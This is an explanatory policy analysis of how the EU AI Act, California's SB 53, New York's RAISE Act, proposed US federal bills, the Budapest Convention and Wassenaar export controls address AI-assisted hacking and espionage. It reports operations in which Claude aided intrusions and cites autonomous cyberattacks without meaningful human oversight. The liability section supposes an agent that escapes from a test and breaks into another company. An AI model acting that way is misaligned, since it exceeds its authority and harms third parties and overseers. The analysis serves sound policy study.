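Z.ai and Moonshot decided for themselves how long to hold back their models' weights, just as Anthropic and OpenAI decide which defenders to trust. Some recent laws turn such choices into duties for companies that develop the most capable models, and punish companies that neglect them. Older criminal laws and export controls apply to people who make, sell or use intrusion tools, whether or not AI helped write them.

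### The EU's AI Act and its code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four of them: evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model from theft.

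A code of practice fills in the details of these general duties. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists cyber offence among four risks that every signatory has to assess. This risk includes significantly lowering the barrier to entry for attackers, so signatories have to consider how much a model helps beginners as well as what it can do alone.

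Signing is voluntary, as ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. From 2 August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, on 27 March, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The RAISE Act copies most of California's definitions.

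| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations used in training | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Annual revenue above which all duties apply | No threshold | $500 million | $500 million |
| Start | August 2025, fines a year later | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
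| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In both states, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, any frontier developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million in Europe, but only $1 million for a violation in California.

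The definition of catastrophic risk matters more for espionage than the size of the fine. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model also has to contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The list doesn't include expert-level help for a human hacker.

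Both states count the help an AI gives people with biological weapons, but not with hacking. GTG-1002's operators approved the move from exploring to attacking, and people directed GTG-20006's intrusions, so neither operation would clearly qualify, however much Claude contributed. The ShinyHunters affiliates who let an AI move through their victims' networks on its own come closer to qualifying, but they probably did less than $1 billion in damage. Spying on an exile's phone would never reach that threshold. Stealing a missile design might, though lawyers could still dispute whether a company has "lost" a file that the thief only copied.

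The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader because it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Illegal surveillance of a journalist could perhaps count even if it caused no financial loss.

Both states also exclude risks from information that is publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can cite free hacking tools and published guides to show that information is already available, but not a rival's chatbot that gives the same answer. This baseline without AI avoids the gradual rise in risk that comparing a model with other recent models allows.

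The states' laws may still affect hacking risk indirectly, because they penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. If a company's framework promises to block spyware requests, a prosecutor could try to enforce that promise, though the company might reply that the law covers only promises about catastrophic risk. The company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

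President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). So developers can't be certain that either state's rules will last.

### Three federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. For months before that, the Trump administration had dismissed security risks from AI and mostly tried to override state safety laws.

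*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three serious proposals were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Two Republicans introduced the original version in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors, to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

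The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release, and models would have to meet government standards. The bill would also include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

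Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed, although the emergency powers would apply almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. AISI estimates that the length of task models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would be handling tasks about 14 times as long after 18 months, so standards written around today's tests would need revising before they took effect.

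### The Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, requires its members to make hacking and related acts crimes. Article 6 extends this requirement to producing, selling, obtaining, importing, distributing or possessing a program for use in such crimes.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* describes how the drafters debated dual-use tools. They rejected a rule that covered only programs made exclusively for crime, because prosecutors could rarely have proved that purpose. They also rejected a rule that covered every program and relied on intent alone. Their compromise covers programs "objectively designed, or adapted, primarily for the purpose of committing an offence". The prosecutor must also prove that the accused specifically intended the program to be used for a crime, either by the accused or by someone else.

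Article 6 doesn't depend on how a person gets the program. Someone who has a model write an espionage tool has most likely "produced" it, just as someone who uses a compiler has produced a program, and in any case possesses it afterwards. Downloading a dual-use program leaves little evidence of purpose, so a written request for a model to adapt it for a named ministry's mail server may make a prosecutor's work easier.

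The law is hardest to apply to programs that look innocent. A script that copies every document to a remote server isn't designed primarily for crime, and an agent can write one when it needs it, use it and delete it. The prosecutor would then have to rely on the break-in itself, which is already a crime under other articles.

An AI company is unlikely to break this rule by selling a general-purpose model, because few people would call such a model primarily a hacking tool and the company doesn't intend its customers' crimes. The seller of WormGPT 4, who advertises ransomware in 30 seconds, has a much weaker defence on both points. Article 6 also covers passwords, access codes and similar data, so it probably applies to people who sell stolen keys to AI accounts.

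The treaty exempts tools made for authorised testing or for protecting a system. Its requirement of criminal intent also protects security researchers, including one who has a model write an exploit and tries it only on a computer at home. Probing a stranger's server without permission is riskier, even with a good motive. Countries can add conditions to the offence of unauthorised access and may opt out of much of Article 6, so research that is legal in one country can be legally doubtful in another.

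### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods need an export licence. In 2013 the members added intrusion software to their list, defining it as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections to take data, change it or run someone else's commands.

The controls cover software and equipment specially designed to generate, control or deliver intrusion software. They also cover the technology for developing intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. A surveillance vendor therefore needs a licence to sell a government a complete system for infecting phones, but the government's targets don't need one to take their infected phones abroad.

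The word "generate" doesn't bring in general code-writing models, because they also write things like photo scripts and tax software and so aren't specially designed for intrusion. A version adapted to write exploits for approved testers, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, comes closer to meeting that description, as does scaffolding built only for attacks. Their suppliers might well need legal advice before serving customers abroad.

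The Wassenaar export controls were meant for sales, where an official can examine the product, the customer and the shipment. AI code generation often removes the sale. A spy who writes a tool with a downloaded model in their own country exports nothing. Downloading the model usually falls outside the controls too, because they exempt software that anyone may obtain and pass on freely. If the model is hosted abroad, the code does cross a border, but the provider would have to recognise one controlled answer among millions of ordinary ones.

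Researchers objected strongly to the 2013 wording because they feared they would need a licence to send details of a flaw to a software maker in another country. In 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to incidents from the technology controls. A researcher who uses a model to write an exploit that proves a flaw to the software's maker can probably rely on this exemption, but a company that sells attack tools to foreign testers may still need a licence.

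### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools and services. Participating states agreed on a voluntary code of practice in April 2025. It covers how governments should regulate vendors, choose whom to buy from, and supervise their own use of what they buy.

Such a code might influence a government that wants a good reputation and needs a vendor. AI agents reduce the need for a vendor, because a government with few programmers could use them to build some of its tools itself. It would then avoid a vendor that other governments can pressure through its contracts, licences and reputation. The code's principles on supervision would still make sense for tools a government builds itself, but the code focuses on commercial ones.

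It probably matters more for vendors that use AI to work cheaply, as the S2T account holder apparently did, because they still have customers. Participants accept that security testing and other legitimate work need some of the same tools, but this is not legally binding, so a researcher accused of a crime still depends on national law.

### Testing and outside checks

Companies already test their models, publish some results and let AISI and others examine them. A legal duty mainly prevents companies from stopping when the results become inconvenient or a competitor gets ahead. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

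The effect of a duty to test depends on who does the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that requiring models to pass a government test works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. AISI worked on Zero Energy for five months, and GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in every run, which supports this concern.

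MONITOR and FRONTIER would have independent organisations do the testing, while the SAFE AI Act would have the government do it. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, because there are only about five leading developers. Private assessors also have a reason to please the companies that choose them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force, without waiting for Congress, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

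### Reports of incidents and of uplift

Anthropic voluntarily published an account of GTG-1002 but left out the technical traces that other organisations wanted. A reporting duty could require a company to give such traces to the authorities, who could then warn other victims. The current duties in California and New York probably wouldn't have required this, because their definitions are narrow. For espionage, it would be better to require a report whenever a model did substantial work in a confirmed break-in, regardless of the damage in dollars.

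Both states keep incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Confidentiality makes sense while an intruder is still in a victim's network, but it means outside researchers will learn little about how often such incidents happen.

RAND has recommended that developers also report uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do. This would give the authorities information that incident reports and tests of a model working alone don't contain. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill from June that would require reports of dangerous capabilities, which are not the same as uplift.

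A company could easily manipulate a single uplift figure. It could compare its model with last year's instead of with no AI, recruit experts who have little to gain from the model, or leave the safeguards on and give participants only an hour. A useful rule would therefore set a minimum sample size and require the company to state the baseline, the participants' skills, the tools and time they had, whether safeguards were active, and the confidence interval.

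Keeping test results current is a harder problem. RAND's trial ran for more than four months, and an agent surpassed its results within half a year. Developers could report cheap agent tests at release and follow them with slower human trials once or twice a year. New York might not need a new law to require this, because the office that enforces the RAISE Act may consider additional reporting requirements when it writes its rules.

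### Liability

Liability could push companies to prevent harm that no regulator has thought of. The Institute for Security and Technology considers it the obligation that gives the others consequences, and the hardest one to turn into a workable standard. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule fits an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company better than it fits espionage, because a spy intends the break-in and has usually deceived the developer.

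A victim who sues over misuse would probably also have to show that the attack would have failed without the model, which is again the question of uplift. Suppose attackers break in 40 times a year without AI and 72 times with it. If AI is responsible for the 32 extra break-ins, the chance that it caused any particular one of the 72 is 44%. If the court requires a cause to be more likely than not, every victim would lose on these figures alone, although the model almost doubled the number of break-ins. A victim of an obvious beginner would have a better case, since the beginner might have been unable to break in without the model.

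Liability also has drawbacks for defenders, because a company that might have to pay for every misused exploit has a reason to refuse penetration testers as well as spies. Legislators could reduce this effect by protecting companies that verify testers carefully and act quickly on signs of misuse. This exemption would need careful wording, since a broad one would remove much of the pressure on companies to prevent misuse.

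### Foreign services, downloaded models and attribution

Intelligence officers who spy on other countries usually act legally under their own country's law and stay there. Russia, China and North Korea haven't joined the Budapest Convention, and they probably wouldn't hand over their own hackers even if they joined. California's and New York's definitions exclude the lawful activity of the US government. Criminal law is more likely to deter the people around an intelligence service, such as contractors, students and surveillance vendors, because they may want to travel, take a job abroad or keep a foreign bank account.

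The two kinds of law apply differently to downloaded models. A developer's duties end in practice once somebody else runs the weights. The EU's duties apply to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, and publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk. The European Commission could therefore demand tests and risk reduction before release, but it can't recall the files afterward. The American state laws also don't treat a person who retrains a published model to write exploits as a frontier developer, because the retraining uses far less computing power than the laws' threshold.

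Article 6 of the Budapest Convention still applies to that person, whichever model wrote the tool, but the police first have to find out about the tool without a provider's records.

Even a careful investigation may not identify who is responsible. Companies and governments can publicly blame a group while some doubt remains, but a criminal conviction requires stronger proof against a particular person. The evidence linking SilkParasite to China, for example, may justify a diplomatic protest but would not be enough to convict anyone.
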